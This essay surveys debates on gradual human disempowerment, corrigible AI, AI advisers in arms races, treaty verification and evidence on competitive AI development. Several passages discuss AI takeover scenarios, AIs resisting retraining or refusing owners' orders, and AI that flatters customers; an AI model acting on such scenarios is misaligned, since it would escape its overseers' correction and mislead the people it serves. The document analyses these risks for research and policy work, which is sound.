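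Obedience does not determine what a government's AI will do, either. Duvenaud imagines a government that deploys an AI slightly more capable than people. Some officials want it to promote world peace and others want it to put their own country first, so they give it a confused mix of instructions, which rival factions keep trying to edit. The AI ends up promoting the growth of one part of the power structure, at the permanent expense of everyone else. This could happen even if the AI accepted every edit and so remained corrigible throughout.

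Concluding that everyone will lose influence, and not just most people, requires a further step. If the directors of an AI company can switch off its AI, and the AI tells them the truth, they still have power even if their former employees have lost theirs. The directors lose that power only if the AI stops serving them, they give it up, or they become unable to use it.

GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, sets out eight ways in which this might happen. A shutdownable AI turns off when asked and does not try to prevent it, though it may get in the way by accident, so corrigibility is a stricter condition. One of the eight routes is that competition eventually produces AI that seeks power or resists shutdown, which could not happen if every AI were corrigible. The other seven remain possible:

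- A few people end up with all the power.
- Owners give up the off switch, perhaps because they have come to see the AI as a worthy successor.
- The law gives AI a right not to be shut down.
- A culture produced mostly by AI persuades people that they ought to hand over control.
- Society depends on the AI so heavily that nobody can afford to turn it off.
- Organisations that use the off switch lose out to those that don't.
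- People never manage to agree on shutting the systems down together.

These scenarios come from a draft and have no estimate of how likely they are, but they show that humans could permanently lose influence even if AI is corrigible. Most people could lose it through ordinary competition, while owners and leaders would lose it only by surrendering control or creating a situation they couldn't escape.

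### Whose extension a corrigible AI is

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disagrees, arguing in a comment on Mowshowitz's review that corrigibility would solve precisely this kind of problem. He uses the word more narrowly than Christiano does, to mean that an AI works as an extension of its user. He compares such an AI to prosthetic legs, as opposed to a sedan chair that other people carry. Someone who uses it becomes more capable without handing anything over. Wentworth admits that corrigibility is still a concept and a long way from a technical plan.

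Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, replied that the paper's authors see it differently, and suspected they would expect people to lose control even if everyone had a corrigible AI to represent them. Duvenaud confirmed this, writing that even AI representatives that serve each person faithfully won't necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour. He is not certain, and thinks the answer depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He gives the example of AI diplomats in an arms race.

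Wentworth seems right about the user. But the insurer's AI is an extension of the insurer, so it doesn't help a tenant whose landlord has a claim with that insurer. The tenant would need an AI too, and the outcome would then depend on how the two AIs compare.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, expects the tenant's AI to lose. As an illustration, he supposes that individuals have 60% of the agency in the world, and corporations and states have 20% each. If AI made individuals three times as effective and corporations and states ten times as effective, the individuals' share would fall to 31%, even though nobody had become less capable.

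Kulveit gives two reasons why institutions would gain more from AI than individuals would. A company now relies on human thinking, so someone who sues it faces, at worst, the best lawyers it can hire. With AI, the company can buy far more computing power than the person suing it. Its AIs can also share information and follow a single plan, while individuals' AIs serve people who want different things. Duvenaud adds that a government may not let its citizens have an AI that would help them organise a very effective protest, so they might get restricted versions.

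A smaller share matters most when people compete for the same thing. An AI doctor is just as useful to a patient even if a corporation has a better one, but the stronger side usually wins a lawsuit or a land auction. Duvenaud compares people to monkeys who live in a forest beside a city and have loyal human representatives. The representatives can see what is happening, but they earn less than humans who work for themselves. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell the forest, and then they spend all their money on rent.

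Kulveit calls his view a bet, and nobody has good evidence either way. His research group tried to study how AIs of different abilities bargain, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funds. He still thinks personal AI representatives would help at the margin, and the paper recommends developing them. He also wants a state committed to empowering its citizens, because corrigibility can keep a person in control of their own AI without protecting them from anyone else's.

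### Who keeps the money and the power

Tom Davidson raises several objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, including one about who would receive the income from AI's work. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs did earn wages, companies could keep making copies until the wages barely covered their running costs, and governments could tax whatever was left. Rich humans would then remain the main customers, so culture would have to appeal to them.

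Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to owners, and a tenth of households own all the capital and earn a tenth of the wages. The other households receive 54. AI then raises output to 300 and eliminates wages. Humans as a group still receive all the income, but nine-tenths of households receive nothing. A tax of 18% would pay them 54 again, and a tax of 54% would restore their old share. But they would have to get a state that no longer needs their work to impose the tax.

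Davidson accepts that wealth would be highly concentrated. He suggests that the state give everyone money from AI taxes, make them invest it, and let them spend only the returns, so they don't need a new payment every year. They would still need the state to protect their property. Duvenaud points out that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while someone who lives entirely on capital may never recover. Ordinary people may also struggle to buy the right assets. When he was interviewed, they couldn't invest directly in Anthropic or xAI, though this changes once a company lists its shares.

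Duvenaud doubts that even the owners are safe. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats had land and political connections and could see industry growing, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings fared no better. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he does not decide how to spend it.

These comparisons are weaker than they look. The aristocrats lost power to other people, who owned the factories. English kings lost power in open conflict, when Parliament's side fought a civil war and executed one king, and a revolution later removed another, but a corrigible AI would not rebel. Duvenaud concedes that he has no conclusive account of how humans would end up without even a small permanent income from the AI economy.

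Davidson also argues that the leaders of states and AI companies would see their own loss of power coming because truthful AI assistants would warn them, and he expects them to be able to coordinate in response. Duvenaud replies that a warning is not enough if acting on it requires giving up too much, and that people could lose power even if they plainly see it coming.

The second half of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contains Davidson's strongest argument against his own view. In his scenario, companies sell AI that flatters customers because customers prefer it, and governments want AI that justifies whatever they are already doing. The companies come to believe their own marketing, until even their staff have no truthful AI to consult. A few people insist on the truth and invest well, but they own less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose every vote.

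Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects. Employees would also want truthful AI for themselves. Corrigibility gives an AI's overseer some extra protection, but a chatbot's overseer may be the company that sells it. The company could then get truthful answers while the chatbot tells customers whatever helps sales.

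His last objection about power is that a few people would probably end up with it. He guesses that, with technical alignment solved, the disempowerment of all humans is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The figure comes from rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper, but Duvenaud's own forecast is similar. He thinks gradual disempowerment will most likely lead to something faster, such as a coup once AI runs much of the military.

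All of these objections are much more reassuring for people who own or control AI than for everyone else. Someone who lives on wages loses their income unless the state shares out the profits. They may get the same warning as a head of government but have no power to act on it. Knowing that other humans had ended up in charge would be little comfort to them. The objection about capital could reassure everyone, but only if everyone owned enough capital and could count on keeping it.

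### What has to survive for a reversal to work

Davidson has another objection, which applies to both owners and workers. Because disempowerment would be gradual, he argues, people could study it as it happens and respond then, with help from powerful AI. He would therefore put off most work on the problem. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of gradual scenarios, notes that these scenarios depend on uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, people would have even longer to respond.

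Waiting is sensible only if people will still be able to respond later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the same test to permanent disempowerment, which requires people to lose their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI or temporary delegation therefore does not qualify.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how those means could disappear. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement to save money, its people lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to contest the AI's decisions. They keep their votes and their formal authority, but eventually can't use them to much effect. The paper presents this as a theory and has no measurements of how fast it happens, but an assessor can look for the losses it predicts:

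- Staff: does the organisation still employ enough people to do the work, or to supervise a different system?
- Skills: have those people done the work recently without AI?
- Suppliers: could another system take over, and would it fail in different ways?
- Legal powers: who has the right to stop the AI, change its goals or overturn its decisions?
- Bargaining strength: can the people who want a change withhold anything that the organisation needs?
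- Rivals: what would the change cost if competitors did not make it too?

The right comparison is with what people could do before they delegated, because nobody had complete control even then. David Manheim, commenting on GideonF's post, points out that most citizens of a democracy might want a company to turn off a data centre and still be unable to make it happen.

People can also take back control without returning to manual work. A bank that can't go back to paper ledgers can still change its software, and the overseer of a corrigible AI can often just change the AI's instructions. If the AI makes better decisions than people do, as Davidson thinks an aligned AI could, they may never want to reverse the delegation, but the check is meant to show whether they could.

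### A bank after five years

Five years ago, a hypothetical bank had 200 loan officers who decided 1,000 applications a day. The bank then gave these decisions to a corrigible AI, kept 40 officers to handle complaints, and stopped hiring. Customers like getting an answer in minutes, so the bank now receives 2,000 applications a day.

If 15% of the remaining officers left each year, the bank now has 18. If each decides five applications a day, they could decide 90 between them, less than 5% of the total. The bank would need 400 officers to decide every application. If each experienced officer can train four more in a year, and nobody else leaves, the bank will have 90 officers after one year and 450 after two. If it were starting with only three officers, it would still have too few after three years. These estimates assume that people who have spent five years answering complaints can still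 judge a loan, which the bank should test.

A single bank could rebuild faster by hiring officers from its rivals. That won't work if the rivals have let theirs go too, so delegation may be very hard to reverse across the whole industry even if any one bank could reverse it alone.

Corrigibility helps a lot if the bank has time, because the bank can keep the AI running for the two years and have it help train the new officers. But if the bank has stopped trusting the AI's decisions, it has to find a replacement at once or stop lending. It may also discover the problem late, because bad loans can take years to default. By the time the bank finds a fault from the first AI-approved loans, more than half of the 40 officers may have left. If the AI approves half of all applications, it will have made over 900,000 loans by then, and switching it off will not undo any of them.

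Another supplier's AI could take over much sooner than new staff, as long as the bank has kept its records in a form that other systems can read. But if both suppliers built their products on the same model, the replacement may have the same fault. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* attributes humanity's resilience to its many parts, which have historically failed in different ways. The bank could send a sample of applications to a second supplier every month and compare the decisions to find out whether the two systems fail in different ways.

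The legal position can worsen for ordinary reasons. GideonF suggests that people might remove an off switch because they fear a cyberattack or don't trust their fellow board members to use it properly. The bank's directors could do this without wanting to give the AI more power. Legislators might later give AI a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, or allow companies to operate without a human in charge. They could repeal such laws, but by then the bank might have nobody left with the authority to act.

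Bargaining power has also shifted. The remaining 18 officers can't stop the bank's lending by going on strike, as the original 200 could have. Borrowers who want a person to decide their application can threaten to leave only if another bank offers that. The AI's supplier has become much stronger, and how much it can demand depends on what a reversal would cost the bank.

That cost depends on the other banks. Suppose lending earns this bank $125 million a year and each officer costs $100,000. If every bank returns to human decisions, this one keeps its customers and spends $40 million on 400 officers. If it returns alone, 40% of its borrowers leave for banks that answer in minutes. It then loses $50 million in earnings and spends $24 million on the 240 officers it still needs, for a total cost of $74 million.

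Now suppose that a fault in the AI costs the bank $60 million a year. The bank makes $65 million if it keeps the AI, $51 million if it reverses alone, and $85 million if every bank reverses. It will therefore keep an AI that it knows is faulty and could switch off, even though it would make more if every bank switched theirs off. This happens whenever the fault costs between $40 million and $74 million a year. GideonF adds that each organisation would like the others to reverse first, so that it can outcompete them before it reverses too. A supervisor with the power to order every bank to reverse at the same time could solve this problem, except where foreign banks compete for the same borrowers.

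The same figures show how much bargaining power the supplier has gained. If the AI works well and no other supplier can replace it, the supplier can raise its price by almost $74 million a year before the bank would do better to go back to having people make all the decisions. A second supplier would limit the increase to roughly the cost of switching.

The bank could have protected itself by keeping 80 officers in regular practice instead of letting the number fall to 18. This would cost an extra $6.2 million a year and cut the time needed to rebuild from two years to one. If the bank would otherwise have to stop lending for that second year, it would avoid losing up to $125 million, so the extra officers are worth the cost if the chance of needing them is more than about 5% a year. They could spend their time deciding a sample of real applications, which would also reveal some of the AI's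 errors. But a rival without this reserve saves $6.2 million a year, which it can use to offer cheaper loans until it needs the officers.

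## Whether obedient AI advisers would help rivals agree

Each bank's AI could tell its directors that every bank would earn more if they all went back to having humans make the decisions. States and AI companies might get similar advice about a race that threatens everyone, but it is unclear whether the advice would help them agree to stop.

In 2024, Seth Herd asked whether people might die even if developers succeed in building AI that follows instructions. He expects the first AGIs to obey their owners, because those owners like power and because obedience seems easier to build than good values. He thinks AGI will probably spread, because he doubts that the first owner will stop others from building it. Eventually one owner may tell an AGI to hide, build its own factories, make itself smarter and take over. Herd compares this situation to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number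 of players, in which the first to attack wins. He acknowledges good arguments against this outcome but still finds it frighteningly likely.

### Whether the first attacker would win

Herd thinks that if AI improves fairly slowly, its first owner could stop the spread only by sabotaging rival projects and then watching the whole world for new ones. The attempt might fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge may not dare to try. He thinks a government is more likely to try, but also more likely to cause an escalation.

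One commenter saw a contradiction here. If AGI is so powerful that the first attacker wins, the first owner could have used it to stop AGI from spreading. If it is less powerful than that, an attacker can't prevent someone else from building another AGI and displacing the attacker. Another participant answered that stopping the spread might be possible but so bloody that owners keep putting it off until somebody worse attempts it.

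Both steps of Herd's argument can be true if some owners are more willing to attack than others. If each owner has a 5% chance of being willing, the first will very probably hold back, but the chance that at least one would attack is 23% with five owners and 64% with 20. The objection still has some force, because the first owner faces no rivals with AGI, while a later attacker does. The more AGI has spread, the less clear it is why attacking first would guarantee victory.

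AI may not guarantee victory even for an owner with a long lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss whether AI could give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that the country could get its way in every area of power indefinitely. The United States would have to be able to limit the harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which is very hard against a nuclear power. Patell and Guest consider it far from clear that this will be possible.

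A commenter on Herd's essay suggested that extra owners might even deter an attack, because the others would have a reason to unite against the attacker. But they would have to know who the attacker was and still be able to strike back, and in Herd's scenario the attacker hides until it is ready.

After these exchanges, Herd concluded that people could survive with a handful of AGIs under a few governments, but not indefinitely. For example, if each of five owners has a 0.5% chance of attacking in any year, the chance of at least one attack in 50 years is 71%. Herd hopes that the first leaders to talk to a superhuman AGI will see the danger, declare a moratorium and share the benefits of AGI widely enough to win other governments' support.

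### What honest advice could change

Another commenter on the essay was more hopeful because every major player would have a superhuman adviser. If racing leads to disaster and a better cooperative option exists, each adviser should be able to see this and tell its owner. A corrigible AI would not hide this, but it would still race if its owner insisted after hearing the warning.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson also expects leaders to cope. He argues that only a few states and companies are in the lead, that perhaps dozens of people control them, and that governments can regulate the companies. He thinks these people will probably face the same dilemma repeatedly, so each can hold back as long as the others do.

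Herd and Davidson therefore disagree partly about whether there will be a next round. Suppose two states face the insurers' prisoner's dilemma, and each values a period at 90% of the one before. If both always hold back, each gets 3 per period, worth 30 in total. A state that attacks gets 4 at once. If the attack succeeds for good, it gets 4 in every later period too, and if it fails, both states race from then on and get 2. With a chance of success *w*, attacking is worth

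4 + 9 × (4*w* + 2(1 − *w*)) = 22 + 18*w*,

which is more than 30 if *w* exceeds 44%. Davidson's reasoning works below that figure and Herd's above it.

An honest adviser would be very useful to a leader who thought an attack had a 60% chance of success when the real chance was 20%. But if the real chance were 60%, the adviser would have to report that attacking was worthwhile, at least for a leader who cared only about its expected gains and losses. Honest advice can therefore prevent a war that would start from a mistake, but not one the attacker correctly expects to gain from. Advice might help more in an assurance game, where each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, provided the adviser had good evidence about the rival.

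Advisers could also change how seriously leaders take the danger. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that many of the leaders who signed nuclear treaties strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. It would help a great deal if AI could persuade leaders of a real danger before they had to live through a crisis like that.

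Obedient AI advisers could help only if leaders listened to them. A commenter on Davidson's notes asked why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers, or listen to them, when better ones are available. MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expects AI advisers to help but thinks that human brains and institutional schedules will still limit how fast leaders can make good decisions. If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted only 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision. MacAskill therefore wants work on some agreements, such as how to share power after AGI, to begin before AI speeds everything up.

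### AI diplomats in an arms race

Duvenaud is less sure that good advice would be enough. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with an AGI as its diplomat. The more sophisticated diplomats might compete to commit themselves first, or use other exotic strategies that prevent a settlement. The less sophisticated ones might refuse a complicated power-sharing agreement in case it eventually left their states powerless.

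A race to commit can start even when both sides want a deal. Suppose an agreement between two states would create a gain of 10. If neither commits in advance, they split it equally. If one binds itself to accept nothing less than 8, the other does best to take the remaining 2. If both bind themselves this way, their demands total 16 and there is no deal. When the states choose at the same time and neither has an advantage, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to commit 60% of the time. They therefore fail to agree 36% of the time, even though both are rational and fully understand the game.

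Corrigibility may help rivals agree by making threats less credible. If a state's AI diplomat makes a hard demand but the state can order it to accept much less, the rival has good reason to call its bluff. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems able to make credible commitments could also enable extortion and brinkmanship. An AI that its owner can always overrule is poorly suited to these tactics, but its promises will be less credible for the same reason.

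Duvenaud asks whether collective action problems get easier as everyone gets smarter. They could get easier or harder, because smarter negotiators should be better at finding deals and predicting what will happen without a deal, but also at hiding violations and inventing threats. An experiment could give both sides steadily more capable AI and record how often they reach an agreement, but real rivals may not advance at the same pace. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that American models stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. In Duvenaud's example, the fear of a complicated treaty comes from such a gap and might disappear if the diplomats were equally capable.

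Whether rivals agree also depends on what he calls the tax for coordinating. In the example with two states, permanent restraint is worth 30 to each and permanent racing is worth 20. An agreement is still worthwhile if inspections, lost secrets and delays reduce each state's payoff by less than 10. If the reduction is larger, both states will race, however good their advice is.

### Why an obedient AI cannot bind its owner

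Even if the advisers find a good agreement, each state needs a reason to believe that the other will keep it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls the inability to make credible commitments a key reason rational actors sometimes fail to cooperate. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose that states address this problem by using AI agents that follow the states' treaties. A corrigible AI could follow a treaty and help inspectors check that its owner was complying, but its owner could later tell it to stop doing either.

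The economist Thomas Schelling saw that a player can gain by limiting its own choices. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of a player who hands the game to an agent with irreversible instructions. Suppose state B decides whether to race, and state A's AI then responds. In the insurers' prisoner's dilemma, B expects A to race whatever B does, so both race and each gets 2.

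Now suppose A orders its AI to hold back if B does and to race otherwise, and that B can see the order and A can't change it. B gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing, so both hold back. But if A can secretly change the order, it can let B hold back and then race for a payoff of 4. B foresees this and races, so the original order has no effect.

In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) studied this problem for people who hire agents under contracts that outsiders cannot see. He showed that such contracts cannot serve as commitments if everyone knows that the person and the agent want the same things and that some contract would solve the usual problems of getting the agent to do the job. A perfectly corrigible AI comes close to this case because it has no interests of its own that conflict with its owner's orders.

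Katz also found that hidden contracts can work as commitments when these conditions fail, as they usually do with human agents. For example, a company may have to pay its sales staff a commission to make them work hard, so rivals can expect the staff to chase every sale even without seeing their contracts. A government that relies on human officials gains credibility in a similar way, because some of them may refuse to break a treaty or may tell the press if the government breaks it. If obedient AI replaced these officials, the government would be easier to run, but others would have less reason to believe its promises.

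*Law-Following AI 3* draws the related conclusion that an AI willing to do whatever its owner intends, even if it is illegal, can discourage rivals from making agreements. Two leading states might consider agreeing not to race and to split the economic gains from AGI, but neither has much reason to sign if it expects the other's AI to help break the agreement once AGI exists.

### What inspection and shared control would add

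An inspector can deter cheating without catching every case. If B discovers a changed order in time, it can race too, and A gets 2 instead of 4. If the chance of discovery is *q*, changing the order is worth 4 − 2*q* to A, so A gains nothing by it when *q* is at least 50%. But if winning the race in secret were worth 40, the inspector would have to catch A at least 97% of the time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore considers states that may spend billions of dollars to defeat verification.

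According to Patell and Guest, B would have to check that A's known AI systems could not or would not help break the agreement, and that A was not hiding other powerful systems. Both are hard to verify. Even a thorough inspection may quickly go out of date, because anyone with access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests.

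In theory, AI systems could solve this by reading each other's code before they act. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that this approach can fail when someone can change the code after the inspection or when the inspection is incomplete. Davidson, arguing against his own optimistic view, adds a political obstacle. To verify a rival country's AI, a country's own AI might have to inspect all of the rival's training data and code. The rival would refuse, because it couldn't be sure the inspecting AI would keep its secrets without first verifying that AI in the same way.

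Hardware might help rivals agree. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that could either prove that a state was following an agreement, leaving other states to retaliate if it stopped, or enforce the agreed rules directly. The technology may still be several years away.

States could also share control of an AI that monitors their agreement, so that it accepts new orders only if both approve. Neither could then secretly tell it to ignore violations, but a state that benefited from a fault in the monitor could veto the repair. It might be better to let either state shut the monitor down, but require both to agree before changing its orders. Either state could then stop a dangerously faulty monitor, and a state that wanted to leave the agreement would have to do so openly, which would warn its rival. The warning would help little,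 however, if the rival had no time to catch up.

Partial reassurance could prevent a war. Patell and Guest worry that a rival might attack the United States to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 20% chance that the United States would then destroy the rival. The rival's overall chance of being destroyed this way is 5%. If it would attack only when that chance is above 4%, lowering the 20% estimate to 15% would prevent the attack, because the overall chance would fall to 3.75%. If the rival were certain that the United States was about to gain the advantage, the same estimate would have to fall to 4% or less.

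Spending money to look peaceful would not convince a rival, because an aggressive state would gain even more than a restrained one from keeping its rival calm and would willingly spend as much. A deposit that a state loses if it breaks its promise is more convincing in principle. But the deposit might have to be larger than the gains from dominating everyone else, and a state that had achieved such dominance may not care about losing it.

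### An AI that refuses its owner's orders

To make a promise binding, a state could build an AI that would refuse to break it, whatever the state later ordered. Patell and Guest discuss this as a "foreclosure guarantee", their term for an action that makes it very hard or impossible for a state to destroy its adversaries. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI refuse reliably. The refusals would also have to cover research, because a state could use an apparently harmless discovery to make a weapon without further help from the AI.

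An AI that refused forbidden orders but still let its owner retrain or replace it would not bind the owner for long. Patell and Guest therefore consider an AI that also refuses to help build a successor unless the successor has the same guarantee. But the owner could still build a successor without the AI's help. To hold, the guarantee would have to survive the owner's attempts to remove it, and an AI that resisted those attempts would no longer be corrigible.

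Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* explains why an AI that resists retraining is dangerous. Training might teach an AI to give the right answers about ethics without changing its underlying goals, much as an employee might pass a diversity course without believing it. People who discovered this could retrain a corrigible AI, but perhaps not one that resisted.

Suppose that with an obedient AI, there is a 20% chance that some state will break a treaty, and half of such breaches end in catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then 10%. An AI that permanently refused to break the treaty could remove this risk, but training might leave it with a flaw that would cause a catastrophe unless people could correct it. If the chance of such a flaw were above 10%, the treaty would be safer with the obedient AI. Even if training left no flaws, the technique could be misused because,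 as Patell and Guest point out, a method that permanently locks in respect for other states' sovereignty could just as easily lock in a malicious principle.

Critics of unconditional obedience think the danger from owners is greater. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate, but an obedient AI could replace them. The critics want an AI that accepts corrections its designers would have approved of and refuses exploitative ones. A commenter on Peter McCluskey's essay *Corrigibility Scales to Value Alignment* raises a similar objection and expects rival owners with corrigible AIs to end up in a winner-take-all conflict. The commenter argues that AIs that had learned human values would refuse to kill everyone and would restrain their owners' quarrels. The commenter also estimates that 2–4% of owners are sociopaths, with possibly a higher share among technology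 magnates and authoritarian leaders.

McCluskey accepts that others may find an AI that serves one owner harder to trust than an AI with published principles, which could make an international agreement harder to reach. But he doubts any alternative is safer, because developers who can't make an AI corrigible probably can't give it exactly the right values either. He hopes corrigible AIs would persuade their owners to slow down if a race left too little time for supervision. He seems optimistic about how persuasive they would be when a state can profit by attacking, but his argument about the alternatives is more convincing.

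A commenter on Herd's essay added that values are not "sticky". An owner with access to a model's weights can turn an AI with good values into one that simply obeys, without making it much less capable. Rivals would therefore have to trust the owner not to do this, or find a way to check, as they would with a corrigible AI.

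## How AI developers and test subjects have behaved under competition

Game theory shows when rivals have a reason to give up oversight, but real people may be more or less careful than the players in its models. Evidence of how people behave comes from an experiment, role-playing games, a survey of experts and the conduct of AI companies. Nobody can observe the same company with and without rivals, and a company without rivals would also profit from moving fast, so in each case something other than competition might explain what people did.

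### A race between paid players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked them to act as two companies in a technology race. Each round, both players simultaneously chose either a safe move, which took them forward 1 step, or an unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

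The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. In every round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose the safe move and 2 each if both chose the unsafe one. If they chose differently, the player who made the unsafe move earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6.

Unsafe moves put these earnings at risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything from the race. The chance of this was the share of their moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk. The rules imply the following expected earnings for each player in a nine-round race:

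| Maximum risk | Both always safe | One unsafe move against a rival who is always safe | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 |

Players in every group were strongly tempted to play unsafely, because a single unsafe move was enough to take the whole prize from a careful rival and carried only a 10% chance of a setback even in the 90% group. In the 10% group, two players who were always unsafe did slightly better than two who were always safe, so unsafe play there was not a collective action problem.

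Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected players to be safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected each player's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe moves. The data supported neither. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the average share of unsafe moves after the first round was 56% in both groups.

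The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players made unsafe moves 64% of the time. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, and the groups differed in makeup. About 69% of players in the 10% group were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. A regression controlling for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk found no clear difference between the groups.

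In an exploratory analysis, which looked for patterns the researchers had not planned to test, players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one. If a player had just played safe, was roughly level with the opponent, and otherwise had a 50% chance of making an unsafe move, the opponent's unsafe move would raise that chance to about 65%. The preregistered type of regression, which accounts for each pair's general level of unsafe play, gives a smaller increase, to about 57%, which narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

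The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind made more unsafe moves on average than players who were ahead. But in the regressions, a lead clearly reduced unsafe play only after a round in which both players had been safe, and only if the analysis controlled for each player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates link a bigger lead to slightly more unsafe play.

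Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players imitate successful strategies. At a maximum risk of 90%, the best strategy in the model is to start safe and then copy the opponent's last move. Real players acted unsafely more than half the time at that level of risk, and the model fitted their choices best when it included a lot of random behaviour.

It is hard to draw conclusions about firms from this experiment. Every participant had a rival, so it cannot show that having one made people less safe. An unsafe move also earned more points in each round regardless of the race, so a person playing alone for the same points might have chosen it too. A single-player version would help separate the desire to beat a rival from the desire to earn points.

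The prize was also only £2, and players couldn't talk to each other or make an agreement. A company may be more careful than the players were, because it has lawyers, directors and a reputation, and a setback could ruin it. But setbacks in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, while much of the damage from a company's setback can fall on others. The experiment gives some reason to think that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves. Finding out whether companies do the same requires evidence of what companies have done.

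### Simulation games and expert opinion

Simulation games are closer to the real setting but much less controlled. In a 2025 article in the journal *Futures*, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Alexander Saeri drew lessons from 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Over four years, the facilitators repeatedly saw races destabilise the simulated world. They also saw players negotiate international agreements, which were then hard to maintain.

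The game lets people bargain, spy and respond to crises, none of which was possible in the online experiment. But its designers wrote the rules, and the facilitators chose which patterns to report. Players at a workshop about AI races may also race because they think that is the point of the exercise. The sessions are more useful for finding ways an agreement might fail than for estimating how often real agreements would fail.

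Saeri also led *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 AI risks on a five-point severity scale. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

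On average, the experts who rated competitive dynamics gave them a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures against the risks of AI. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical and affordable measures, the estimate fell to about 7%, one of the largest reductions for any risk in the survey. The experts were not asked which measures would work.

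These figures are opinions, and the experts were not chosen for their record as forecasters. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the ratings probably came disproportionately from people already worried about those risks. When all the experts picked their three biggest concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices. The survey's definition of competitive dynamics also assumed that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, so the survey isn't evidence that it does.

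### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Developers' own policies are better evidence that competition affects safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before the company trains or releases it. All three frameworks account for the possibility that rivals will require less.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework added an exception that the first version, from December 2023, did not have. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. To use the exception, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall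 risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic has gone further over time in allowing itself to relax its safeguards. In its September 2023 policy, it contemplated looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

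In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards in place. The new policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that some safeguards do much less for society if only one company adopts them, so its own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This condition is looser than OpenAI's because it doesn't require a rival to release something dangerous first.

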